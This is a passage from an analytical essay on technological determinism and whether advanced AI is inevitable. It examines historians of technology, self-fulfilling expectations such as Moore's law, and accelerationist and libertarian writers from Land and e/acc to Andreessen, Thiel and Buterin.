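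One of his cases was hydrogenation, a way of making chemicals by combining substances with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. The German company IG Farben and its predecessors used it first to make ammonia, then wood alcohol and finally petrol from coal. The American company Du Pont took the first two steps but not the third, even though each step seems to lead to the next. The main difference was that the German state wanted a fuel supply that an enemy could not cut off in wartime. Making petrol tied Farben ever more closely to the Nazi government, and 23 of its executives later stood trial at Nuremberg.

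The economist Brian Arthur described a related mechanism, in which a small early lead can grow into a large one because engineers and users keep improving whatever they already use. IBM, which had a history of antitrust litigation, let other companies copy its personal computer, while Apple refused to license its own design. IBM's design became the standard, although people still argue about which was better. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that a clearly inferior technology is unlikely to keep its lead, because someone can profit by selling the better one cheaply until it catches on. MacKenzie and Wajcman largely accept this, and think early accidents matter most when nobody can be sure which option is better.

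The political theorist Langdon Winner concluded that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before equipment, investment and habit fix their choices. He claimed, for example, that the New York builder Robert Moses designed roads that made travel easier for some kinds of people and harder for others. Winner also warned that nuclear power based on plutonium might require so much surveillance that it would erode civil liberties. But MacKenzie and Wajcman noted that by 1999 uranium had not run short and the modest recycling of spent fuel had led to no such restrictions.

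If Hughes and Winner are right, a claim that a technology is inevitable can become more accurate over time. Legislators who accept the claim while the technology is new give up their influence when they have the most. Waiting for proof that the technology is here to stay may allow it to become entrenched.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that engineers' promises turn into requirements. He and Arie Rip later studied membrane technology, the advanced filtering of liquids and gases. Researchers begin by saying that a field is promising, and officials and managers listen because most of them already believe that some new technology must be promising. Funders then set up a programme, and the promise becomes an agenda with goals and deadlines. Other companies take the programme as a sign that the field is serious and start their own work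 to avoid being left behind. A manager who has no membrane project must then explain why, even if nobody has yet shown that the filters will work as promised.

People at membrane conferences kept asking what Shell was planning and how far the companies in California had got. One man told the researchers that membrane technology must be worth taking into account because someone from a university was now writing its history.

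People can present a future as certain without lying. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (boyd, 2024) describes research by Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi on NASA scientists who projected their current work into the future as if later missions were settled. These plans helped large teams cooperate while their funding was uncertain. An AI company could use a confident forecast in the same way, to keep its staff and investors working towards one goal.

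But expectations don't always come true. *The role of overpromising in system change* compares two waves of enthusiasm for an economy run on hydrogen, one in the 1970s and one around 2000. Both times, people committed to expectations that nobody could meet, and disillusionment followed.

A simple model shows how expectations can speed up a technology's progress, but only to a limit. Suppose a technology would improve by 10 per cent a year if nobody expected anything of it, and each percentage point of expected improvement attracts enough money to add half a point. If companies expect 40 per cent, they get 10 + 20 = 30. If they then expect 30, they get 25, and after that 22.5. The figures approach 20 per cent, the only rate at which companies get what they expect. If *a* is the improvement without any expectations and *b* is the effect of each expected point, with *b* below 1, the stable rate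 is *a*/(1 − *b*). In this example, expectations double the rate of progress but can't hold it at 40 per cent. If the technology doesn't work, *a* is zero and the stable rate is also zero, however large the first promise was.

A bank run depends almost entirely on belief, but technological development also depends on the size of *a*, which varies with physics, existing knowledge and cost.

### Moore's law

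Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a computer chip will double at regular intervals, is the standard example of a self-fulfilling expectation in technology. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made the prediction in 1965. He reasoned mainly about cost, working out for each of several years the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. That number doubled every year across his five data points, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

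Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, shows that the law was less steady than its reputation suggests. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time to about two years, and other people later quoted eighteen months. His 1975 graph had no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make and had trouble finding any from those years. In 1977 his business partner, Robert Noyce, reprinted the graph in two widely read articles without explaining the gap, so readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken progress.

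MacKenzie argued that patterns such as Moore's law last partly because engineers and managers believe they will. A company has to start work on a chip years before it can sell it. Companies used Moore's law to estimate what their competitors would be selling by then, and a company that planned for slower progress risked launching an outdated chip. So companies invested enough to keep up, and their investment kept the prediction accurate. MacKenzie also complained that scholars studied the effects of Moore's law but treated the law itself as "a natural trajectory" with no social causes to investigate.

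Belief in Moore's law only partly explains the progress in chips, because some of that progress came before people relied on the law. Moore said in an interview that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around his 1975 forecast. Yet by then the number of components on the most complex chips had been doubling roughly every year for a decade, faster than it did later. Mollick dates the steadier pattern from the late 1970s, when the industry settled on a few standard products and foreign competitors put pressure on American firms. Using 43 memory chips from then until the mid-1990s, he found that density doubled about every 26 months.

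In Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, chip-industry executive Walden Rhines instead attributes Moore's law to a learning curve, in which the cost of making something falls as manufacturers make more of it. He traces the falling cost of an electronic switch back to vacuum tubes, long before Moore's forecast. A learning curve would explain this earlier progress, which a self-fulfilling forecast can't. But costs keep falling this way only if people keep buying and investing, which depends partly on what they expect. Moore's law probably reflected a real technical opportunity that shared expectations helped companies exploit at a regular pace.

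MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* also calls Moore's law a "magnificent exception" to innovators' generally poor record of delivering what they promise. Someone who judged technical forecasts only by Moore's law would trust them far too much.

### Shared visions and the word "technology"

Expectations about a technology can spread well beyond its industry. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared, publicly performed vision of the future that people expect a technology to bring and that their institutions act on. She and Sang-Hyun Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as keeping a dangerous technology under control, while Korean officials presented nuclear power as a way to develop the nation. The two governments had different ideas of what reactors were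 for, even though reactors work by the same physics in both countries.

Jedlička describes the current disagreement over AI as partly a contest between rival imaginaries, with prominent researchers ranging from very hopeful to very frightened. The concept of imaginaries is useful for explaining why two countries regulate the same technology differently. It is harder to show that an imaginary caused a policy, because a government may adopt a grand vision to justify a policy it had already chosen for other reasons.

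The historian Leo Marx objected to the word "technology" because it lets speakers leave out the people who act. Schneider's *Technology as "an all-purpose agent of change"* quotes a 2010 essay in which Marx wrote that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." For example, the sentence "Technology is changing office work" leaves out the companies that buy software so that they can employ fewer clerks. A union could bargain with those companies, or a legislature could tax them. Schneider tells his students to avoid the word where they can and to say which system they mean.

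This is good advice, but making people the subject of the sentence doesn't settle whether they had a choice. A company whose competitors have all automated may have no realistic alternative.

Despite these scholarly objections, almost everyone else still talks like a determinist. Sally Wyatt argued in a 2008 chapter that managers, engineers and officials use determinism to make sense of events and justify their decisions, so sociologists need to study it even if they think it is false. Determinism also fits ordinary experience, since most people encounter a device only after someone else has designed it. Wyatt admitted that her own colleagues would have little to study if technology had no effects on society.

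Critics of technology can also treat its effects as inevitable. boyd points out that "social media will destroy democracy" is just as deterministic as "social media will connect the world". She thinks critics often drift into such claims because funders and newspaper editors reward them. She would rather people talked in probabilities, since a new technology, like a new law, makes some futures easier to reach and others harder.

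### What the critics have found in AI

Héder makes a conceptual argument about lock-in, in which early choices bind later generations. He suggests that governments may be rushing to regulate AI because it can act on its own, unlike earlier software, and so could produce strong lock-in. He gives a reason to act early but does not measure how much lock-in has already occurred.

Doezema and Frahm, in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), criticize what Jasanoff calls the "law-lag narrative", in which technology races ahead and lawmakers struggle to catch up. They point out that governments have published strategies to promote AI since at least 2017. Britain gave tax breaks to AI companies, and in May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes. Doezema and Frahm conclude that ChatGPT was the "offspring" of policymakers'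 own efforts.

Their evidence shows that governments were actively involved in AI's development, and governments can stop funding research. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT depended on this support. OpenAI raised its money mainly from private donors and investors, and the institutes' funding came after ChatGPT was on sale. Governments may also have promoted AI because they feared falling behind other countries, in which case their involvement is an example of the competition that Dafoe described.

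Bailey and Mansouri (2025) oppose what they call the "inevitability narrative" by collecting cases of resistance. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a commitment that studios would not use AI to replace their writing. Activists in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them. In Chile, a community group campaigned against a data centre because of the water it would use. These cases show that organised people can affect where companies put AI and what they use it for. But only the screenwriters' case ends with a clear concession, and in none of the cases did anyone stop the development of a more capable model. Bailey and Mansouri don't count the campaigns that failed, and they acknowledge that the unfettered rollout of AI is still the most likely outcome.

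Critics can also correctly identify who benefits from a prediction but misjudge the prediction itself. In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) argued that talking about general AI helps companies claim authority over society. He described general AI as "a possibility, not a probability", and compared forecasters who kept postponing its arrival to Harold Camping, a preacher who set a new date for the end of the world after it failed to happen. Davis listed language understanding among the abilities that existing AI lacked. Less than two years later, more than a hundred million people were using a chatbot that could follow written instructions and write working computer programs. His account of corporate power may still hold, but it gave him no reliable way to judge how fast the technology would improve.

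### Form and arrival

The critics' case studies are much better evidence about what form a technology takes than about whether it arrives. According to Klein and Kleinman's *The Social Construction of Technology*, the central claim of Pinch and Bijker's approach is that whatever design finally results, "it could have been different". That may be true of the bicycle's wheels and frame, but someone in 1880 didn't need to know which group would prevail to predict correctly that people would soon be riding a safer, faster bicycle.

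The same applies to AI. If unions, customers or regulators limited it to assisting workers, Barnett and colleagues would be wrong about full automation but could still be right that somebody will build very capable AI. For many people, the form AI takes matters more than whether it is built. A clerk who keeps her job because her employer bought an AI assistant instead of a system to replace her has gained a lot, even though that choice did nothing to stop AI.

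MacKenzie and Wajcman concede that technical change is inevitable, though they don't think any particular change is fixed in advance. They write that market competition forces companies to keep changing their technology, and that war and the threat of war force states to do the same. They add that the pressure depends on a society's institutions. Soviet planners set prices and rewarded factory managers for quarterly output, so a manager who stopped production to install new machinery risked losing his reward. A 1965 reform tied rewards more closely to profit but left the pricing system alone. Managers could then earn most by sticking to old products, and innovation slowed.

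A society can arrange its economy in a way that holds technology back. But MacKenzie and Wajcman also think slow innovation contributed to the Soviet collapse, as a defender of the competition argument would expect.

The choice of cases is also a problem. A long public fight over a technology leaves letters, patents and pamphlets for historians to read, while a technology that developed much as everyone expected is less interesting to write about. MacKenzie and Wajcman say they picked one study of bridge design "because it shows social shaping" even in apparently technical details. That is reasonable for editors who want to illustrate an idea, but it means their collection can show that social choices sometimes shape technology, not how often they do.

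Winner objected on other grounds in a 1993 essay, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He thought constructivists were so interested in how a technology came about that they neglected what it did to people. He also thought they studied the groups who took part in design, overlooked those who had no chance to, and avoided judging whether the result was good. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept part of this criticism. Researchers who identify the relevant groups from documents will tend to miss women, ethnic minorities and manual workers, who were often shut out. A study of AI based on company records could likewise miss the people whose jobs the software was meant to replace.

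### What would count against the critics

The claim that a technology could have developed differently is as hard to disprove as the claim that someone will eventually build it. Nobody can rerun the 1880s to see whether a different bicycle design would have become standard. The critics' view becomes testable only if they say how different the outcome could have been and how likely that was.

Researchers could test the critics' view by drawing a random sample of technologies from old engineering journals, without looking at how they turned out. They would note what form engineers of the time expected each technology to take and when, then check whether organised users, workers or governments had changed the form or the timing. If these groups rarely made any difference, even when well funded and determined, the critics would be wrong about technology in general, however good their account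 of the bicycle.

The critics' case on AI would be weakened most if countries gave developers very different laws and incentives for many years and their companies still produced the same kinds of system at about the same time, without copying one another. That would suggest that social choices matter little for either form or timing. Such independence is hard to achieve, because AI researchers read the same papers. If the systems looked different but were equally capable and arrived together, the critics would be right about form and Barnett and colleagues would be right about timing.

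## Accelerationist, libertarian and techno-optimist writings

MacKenzie and Wajcman conceded that competition forces companies to keep changing their technology. The British philosopher Nick Land made that pressure central to his thought and gave people almost no part in it. In essays from the 1990s, he described capitalism and machine intelligence as one process that drives itself and uses human beings as its material. Few people understood his work at the time. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, he had left academia by 1998. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen listed him among the "patron saints" of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

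### Capital as a runaway process

Land's best-known claim comes from "Machinic Desire", an essay that the British magazine The New World dates to 1993. He wrote that what people see as capitalism's past is really "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. On this view, markets have been building towards artificial intelligence all along, and traders and engineers have served that end without intending it. The essay, collected in *Fanged Noumena*, also calls it naive even to ask whether people want capitalism, because Land thought capital reprograms what they want.

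Land explained the mechanism more plainly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). Positive feedback amplifies a change instead of correcting it as a thermostat does. For example, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound builds to a howl. Land argued that commerce and industry amplify each other in this way, and that mankind is the process's "temporary host, not its master".

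Land also argued that deliberation takes time while events keep speeding up, so a society that starts to discuss the process is already too late to act on the discussion. He offered no ordinary political programme because he saw nobody in a position to carry one out. The point of analysing capitalism, he wrote, "is to do more of it". Spike Art Magazine reports that in his later work he rejected democratic government in favour of rule by technology itself.

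Positive feedback is real, but whether it produces runaway growth depends on how much each round adds to the next. If every extra dollar of output leads to another fifty cents of output, the total levels off at two dollars. If it leads to another $1.10, the total grows without limit. Land's introduction contains no argument that the figure must stay above a dollar when markets fill up, energy runs short or voters object. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a critical article on his idea of capital, accepts that he describes real tendencies in capitalism but doubts that capital has become independent of human minds. Companies still need customers who want their products and courts that enforce contracts.

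Land also dismissed any left-wing version of accelerationism on the ground that whatever keeps feeding acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". By that definition, even a socialist planning office would count as capital if it fed acceleration, so no event could show that anything other than capital was driving it.

One of Land's early ideas gives human belief a larger role than the rest of his theory allows. In "Hypervirus", another essay in *Fanged Noumena*, he observed that companies sell products on the promise of what the products will become, and that anticipating a trend accelerates it. His circle later called such self-fulfilling expectations "hyperstitions", meaning fictions that make themselves real. But if expectations help bring about the future, people should be able to hold it back by widely rejecting them.

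### Acceleration as a left-wing programme

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek also wanted to speed up technology, but they denied that progress was automatic. In their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), they accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They argued that capitalism moves fast but only within fixed rules, and that it wastes much of technology's potential on patent disputes and slightly better gadgets.

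Williams and Srnicek argued that technology is necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action". Their best evidence was the economist John Maynard Keynes's failed prediction, made in 1930, that capitalism would progress to a point where people worked only three hours a day. They replied that work had instead spread into the rest of life, and that machines had made shorter hours possible but nobody had organised to claim them. They therefore called for a network of institutions to develop left-wing ideas, more popular control of the media, and new alliances among workers in insecure jobs. They admitted that all this would need money.

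The Italian theorist Franco Berardi thought the plan would backfire. *Critique of Accelerationism* summarises his view that acceleration in itself only adds to the power of capital. The dispute is about whether a new government could put systems built for profit to other uses. Williams and Srnicek pointed to Project Cybersyn, a computer network for managing the Chilean economy, and to Soviet experiments with mathematical planning. Both failed, and Williams and Srnicek blamed the political and technical limits of the time. These examples show that people have tried to build technology around other goals, but they are poor evidence that doing so works.

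### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) kept Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence and sought a basis for it in physics. Beff Jezos wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with another pseudonymous user, bayeslord. The podcast Bankless later introduced Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded the AI start-up Extropic.

Verdon and bayeslord began with "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, works through England's equations. They build on a result that G. E. Crooks published in 1999 about how unlikely it is for a process to run backwards. When a ball rolls across a pool table and stops, friction turns its motion into heat. The atoms in the cloth could in principle all push together and send the ball back, but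 this is absurdly improbable. In simplified form, Crooks's relation is

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e<sup>Δ*S*/*k*</sup>

where Δ*S* is the entropy, roughly the disorder, that the process adds to its surroundings, and *k* is a very small constant of nature. A 170-gram ball moving at five metres a second gives up about two joules of heat. At room temperature, the odds against seeing it roll back are one in a number with about 200 billion billion digits.

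England used this relation to compare two states that a system might end up in. Four things make one of them more likely than the other:

- it is closer to thermal equilibrium, the state that matter reaches when nothing disturbs it;
- the steps between it and the starting point are easier to take, in either direction;
- on the way there, the system absorbs more work from an outside source and gives it off as heat;
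- the amount given off varies less from one possible path to another.

Other things being equal, matter with a steady outside supply of energy tends towards arrangements that use up more of that energy and give it off as heat. In their argument for e/acc, Verdon and bayeslord extended this tendency from living cells to intelligence, then to companies and whole civilisations, and inferred that physics favours ever larger and more intelligent civilisations.

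But other things are rarely equal. The critique gives the example of Mercury, which gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth but has only 0.38 times its radius, so in total it gets between about two-thirds and one and a half times as much. Mercury turns that sunlight into heat just as the Earth does, yet nothing lives there. To explain the difference, a scientist has to study each planet's chemistry, as she would have had to do without England's equation. The equation also assumes an outside source of energy, and as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole has none. The mathematics may be sound, but it doesn't describe a "will of the universe".

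Thermodynamics also does not determine how fast anything happens. At ordinary pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, yet diamonds last for billions of years. Even if physics did favour superintelligence in the end, a government could not infer from that whether to expect it in ten years or ten million.

The argument also fails as a guide to policy, because a natural tendency isn't necessarily one that people should support. Nature "favoured" high infant mortality for most of human history, and people were right to fight it. The critique adds that someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If the tendency towards greater civilisations were as strong as gravity, nobody would need to join a movement to help it. If people can resist it, they need a reason not to, and physics doesn't supply one.

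Using more energy is also compatible with almost any law. A nuclear war and a programme of state-owned power stations would both release a great deal of energy quickly. A cautious civilisation that survived for a million years could easily use more energy in total than a reckless one that destroyed itself in a century.

Verdon and bayeslord based a more useful argument on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which states that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more among its members. They concluded that societies should let many firms try many things, and that heavy regulation suppresses variety. Ten companies testing ten designs will often find a better one than a ministry that picks a single design. But in Fisher's theorem fitness means success in reproducing, which may be good or bad for everyone else. Variety also helps only if a population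 survives its worst experiments, and people who fear superintelligence doubt that humanity would. Monopolies reduce variety too, so competition law might protect it better than having no rules.

### Cyberspace and the state

Long before effective accelerationism, libertarians claimed that technology would defeat government. John Perry Barlow co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil-liberties group. Angry at a new American law against indecent language online, he wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in February 1996, telling governments that they had no sovereignty there (Barlow, 1996).

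Barlow argued that government controls on the internet would fail because people could copy anything without limit at no cost, and users had no bodies online for the police to arrest. China, Germany, the United States and others might keep the "virus of liberty" out for a while, but not once digital media had covered the world. He called cyberspace "an act of nature", but said in the same sentence that it grew through "our collective actions". He also argued that governments had no moral right to rule the internet, which suggests he wasn't sure that they couldn't.

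In 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down the rules on indecency after a challenge by several groups, including Barlow's own organisation. The law failed because judges applied the Constitution, so his prediction that enforcement would be impossible was never tested there. The Chinese government built a censorship system that works well enough for its purposes. Users and the companies that ran the servers were still within the physical reach of governments. Quartz marked the document's twentieth anniversary with an article titled *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace*.

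Two British writers, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, had already criticised this way of thinking in *The Californian Ideology* (Mute, 1995). They described a mixture of hippie ideals of personal freedom and free-market economics, held together by faith in technology. Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, note that the ideology's elements contradicted each other but were very appealing, and that it was rooted in a commitment to technological determinism. Barbrook and Cameron objected mainly on historical grounds, pointing out that the American government had paid for much of the early internet and that France's state telephone company had put Minitel terminals, which let people look up information and buy things, into millions of homes during the 1980s.

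Barbrook later told Nathan Schneider, in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), that he and Cameron had drawn on Marx and Engels' *The German Ideology*, and that he had mixed feelings about California. Minitel showed that a state could build a popular network with a different design, which contradicts the idea that such networks grow on their own. But the internet later displaced it, and France shut it down in 2012.

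*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investment writer James Dale Davidson and the former newspaper editor William Rees-Mogg, turned Barlow's mood into a theory of history. They argued that a society's form of government depends on how profitable violence is. Factories and farms stay where they are, so an army or a tax office can seize part of what they produce, but encrypted money and online businesses can move abroad in seconds. States would therefore lose the power to tax the rich heavily and have to compete for residents as shops compete for customers.

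Davidson and Rees-Mogg advised readers to prepare for this future, mainly by moving themselves and their wealth out of governments' reach. Advising people to prepare for it, rather than campaign for it, is at least consistent with thinking it inevitable. So far they have been wrong about tax. Governments in rich countries still collect about a third of national income, roughly the same as when the book appeared, partly because banks and online platforms now report what their customers earn.

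### Curves, kinds and permissions

Ray Kurzweil based his case for inevitability on a "law of accelerating returns," which holds that technological progress accelerates because people use each generation of tools to design the next. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he traced the computing power that a dollar could buy across the twentieth century, through five kinds of hardware, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Growth continued through two world wars and the Depression, and whenever one kind of hardware approached its limits, another replaced it. He thought a complete ban on dangerous fields would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground, but he accepted narrower restrictions on particular dangers.

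A smooth curve is weaker evidence of inevitability than it looks. Every couple is free to call off their wedding, but the number of marriages in a large country changes little from year to year because millions of separate decisions average out. Kurzweil's curve likewise averages the decisions of many companies that were all trying to make computers cheaper. It shows that the loss of one firm, or even a world war, made little difference. Most governments have never agreed to limit spending on that work, so the curve can't show what would happen if they did.

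Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a more careful claim. In *The Inevitable* (2016), he argued that broad kinds of technology, such as the telephone, are bound to appear, but particular products, such as the iPhone, aren't. He thought that banning an inevitable technology usually backfires and that people do better to accept it, stay vigilant and shape the details. His view leaves ownership, design and rules open, so it is close to what remains of determinism after the historians' objections. Its weakness is that a writer can define a "kind" as broadly as he likes. If AI that assists doctors and AI that replaces them belong to the same kind, a doctor can't tell from the inevitability of that kind whether she will keep her job.

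Adam Thierer's case for permissionless innovation didn't depend on technology being inevitable. He put the burden of proof on a new product's critics, because nobody can list in advance the benefits a ban would prevent. He also warned about "innovation arbitrage", in which companies move to countries with lighter rules. That makes strict regulation in one country less effective, though how much depends on the industry. A software start-up can move in a week, while a company that wants to sell to 300 million Americans has to obey American law wherever its office is.

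### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, names most of these writers as "patron saints", including Kurzweil, Kelly, Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Andreessen argued that economies can grow only by adding people, using more natural resources or improving technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he concluded that only technology can sustain growth for ever. He called the mechanism for this growth the "techno-capital machine", a term he took from Land. Markets reward good ideas, falling prices leave people with money to spend on new things, and entrepreneurs invent those things.

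But Andreessen completely changed Land's meaning. Land saw people as temporary hosts, and Verdon and bayeslord professed no particular loyalty to biological life. Andreessen insisted that the machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. He also expected people to keep their jobs, because endless human wants will always create more work. Barnett and colleagues expect machines to replace human workers entirely. Two of the most confident recent predictions about technology therefore contradict each other on whether people will keep their jobs, which may be the most important question for an ordinary reader.

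Andreessen's examples also undermine the idea that nobody can stop technology. He recalled President Nixon's 1973 plan to build 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, which the country never carried out, and blamed "bad ideas" that had in effect outlawed nuclear fission. He expected the same ideas to threaten nuclear fusion. He wrote that slowing AI down would cause preventable deaths and that such deaths were "a form of murder", which makes sense only if somebody can slow it down. He called for "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology to make sure that Kurzweil's law is fulfilled, although a law of nature would hold without it. He closed by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who wrote that the future is "open, not predetermined".

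Andreessen's manifesto is better read as a demand than as a forecast. He called techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one, and denied being a utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed on both counts in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto's list of enemies supports Meyer's view that it is political, since it includes socialism, central planning, "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe.

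### Two who think politics matters more

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, is at least as hostile to regulation as Andreessen, but he doesn't expect technology to win by itself. In his 2009 Cato Institute essay *The Education of a Libertarian*, he warned fellow libertarians against believing that technology has a will of its own and will guarantee a freer future. He described a race between politics and technology that either could win. Since then he has often argued that progress outside computing slowed sharply after about 1970, partly because of regulation. In lectures and interviews in 2025, he warned that a world government might come to power by promising to protect people from AI and other dangers, and then halt science. He compared such a government with the reign of the Antichrist.

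Thiel and people who want a treaty on AI both believe that governments acting together could stop the technology. They disagree about whether that would be a rescue or a disaster. Thiel's view is relevant to whether AI is inevitable because he is one of regulation's fiercest opponents and still thinks it could work.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as much as its speed, and that the profit motive alone would not lead to the right direction. He called his alternative d/acc, short for "defensive acceleration", though the "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "differential". He wanted money and talent to go first to technologies that make it easier to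 defend than to attack, such as secure software and air filters that stop diseases from spreading.

This is a version of the differential technological development that Drago favours, and it depends on people being able to tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. That is easy with an air filter but much harder with general-purpose AI, because a system that finds software weaknesses can help people either repair or exploit them.

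### Why campaign for the inevitable?

Critics of Marxism raised this puzzle more than a century ago. Marx and Engels had declared in 1848 that the victory of the working class was inevitable, yet their followers founded parties and organised strikes. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler compared this to forming a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon.

The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov argued in 1898 that human action helps cause a revolution but not an eclipse. An event can be inevitable because people will predictably act to bring it about. An army ten times stronger than its enemy may be certain to win, but only if its soldiers fight. Most serious arguments that advanced AI is inevitable are of this kind. Barnett and colleagues think companies and governments will build it because they will have overwhelming reasons to. This is a prediction about choices, and it would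 fail if those reasons changed.

Plekhanov's answer still doesn't explain why any one soldier should fight if the army will win without him. People who campaign for faster AI could give several reasons for campaigning, and these have different implications.

Even if a technology is certain to arrive, people may be able to change when it does. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each year until it does. It will almost surely arrive eventually, after an average wait of ten years. A campaign that raises the yearly chance to 12 per cent cuts the average wait to about eight years and four months. Marx used similar reasoning when he wrote in *Capital* that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can shorten the birth pangs. In an 1848 speech that Land quotes, he even supported free trade because it "hastens the social revolution". Andreessen's remark about murder is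 also an argument about timing. But a law that cut the yearly chance to 5 per cent would lengthen the average wait to twenty years, so anyone who campaigns because timing matters must also accept that regulation matters.

Even if advanced AI is inevitable, which country or company will lead may still be undecided. Andreessen wanted America and its allies to be strong, and warned that liberal democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals. This is a good reason to want one country or company to develop advanced AI before another, but a poor argument against regulation in general. A government worried about rivals might also restrict exports, guard laboratories against spies or take over the leading project.

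Claims of inevitability can raise morale, because people work harder for a cause they expect to win. The sociologist Max Weber argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* that belief in predestination made many Calvinists work harder, because they took success in their calling as a sign that they were among the chosen. A founder may likewise build AI partly to feel that he is on the side of the future. The comparison is imperfect, because a Calvinist's work could not change God's decision, whereas AI will not exist unless engineers build it.

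Certainty can also make people passive. Before the First World War, Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democrats, called them a revolutionary party but not one that makes revolutions. In 1940, after the Nazis had destroyed the party, the critic Walter Benjamin wrote that nothing had corrupted German workers as much as the belief that they were swimming with the current.

Claims of inevitability can help a movement recruit. Talented engineers and investors would rather join the winning side, and opponents may give up if they think they have already lost. Barlow hoped his declaration would spread by "growing and self-replicating", Andreessen invited readers to "become our allies", and Barnett and colleagues ended their essay with a job advertisement. By attracting supporters and discouraging opponents, a claim of inevitability helps to bring about what it predicts. It would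 attract people equally well if it had been false when the writer made it, so its success in recruiting is no evidence that it was right.

Somebody who builds a dangerous system can excuse it by saying that it would have existed anyway, but this is hard to reconcile with claiming credit for making a cure arrive sooner. Drago's comparison with Calvinism criticizes this attitude, though it is a little unfair to the Calvinists, who held that sinners remained guilty even though God had determined everything in advance.

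The writings seldom show which of these motives mattered most, and one person can have several. An effective accelerationist can sincerely believe that superintelligence is bound to come and still have good reasons to campaign, so campaigning doesn't prove hypocrisy. But she contradicts herself if she tells legislators that their decisions make no difference while paying for a campaign to change those decisions.

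### Are the other camps determinists too?

Oldenburg and Papyshev called Andreessen, MIRI and DAIR all deterministic on the basis of one text from each: Andreessen's manifesto, MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) and DAIR's research philosophy (2022). For each text, they asked what future it describes, who wins and loses, what role science plays, and whether people can affect the outcome.

DAIR is the hardest case for Oldenburg and Papyshev's argument. It rejected the idea that AI has one fixed endpoint and held that refusing to build a system can be the right decision, but they read it as assuming that AI will deepen inequality unless communities fight back. They conclude that every camp presents the future as settled if "left unchecked or unaltered by their prescribed interventions".

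But a warning about what will happen if nobody acts is not a claim of inevitability. A doctor who says an infection will kill her patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist, because she says it to get him to take them. Under Oldenburg and Papyshev's test, almost any urgent appeal would count as deterministic.

Oldenburg and Papyshev might answer that a warning becomes fatalistic in practice when its condition is very hard to meet. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 95 per cent without a treaty and 10 per cent with one, but gives a treaty only a 5 per cent chance. Her overall estimate is about 91 per cent, and she will sound like someone who has given up. But she believes a treaty would remove most of the danger, so she has good reason to work for one. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they complain that each camp recognises only its own remedy. A reader of MIRI's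 statement could conclude that the choice is between a global halt and extinction, and never consider more modest rules.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's design also limits what they can conclude about whole movements. They describe the study as a snapshot, and chose one prominent text for each camp. Three texts are enough to show that deterministic language can appear in very different politics, but not how common it is in any of them. The choice of text matters most for the accelerationists, because Williams and Srnicek argue that technology is never sufficient without political action, while Land is far more deterministic than Andreessen. The three texts also have different purposes. MIRI's is a warning about the future, Andreessen's is a call to action, and DAIR's mainly explains how a research institute wants to treat the people it works with.

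A larger sample gives a more varied picture, at least of company leaders. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He labelled sentences that supported or challenged an excessive trust in technology, then gave each text two scores. The first is the number of supportive sentences minus the number of challenging ones. The second measures how evenly they are balanced, so a text with 30 supportive sentences and 12 challenging ones would have a balance of 40 per cent.

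He found a wide range of views, and some leaders changed theirs considerably over time. Support for what he calls techno-supremacy generally rose after ChatGPT launched, but the range of views also widened. The dominant story combined promises of a utopia with claims that progress was inevitable. Executives also often mentioned a risk only to introduce more technology as the cure.

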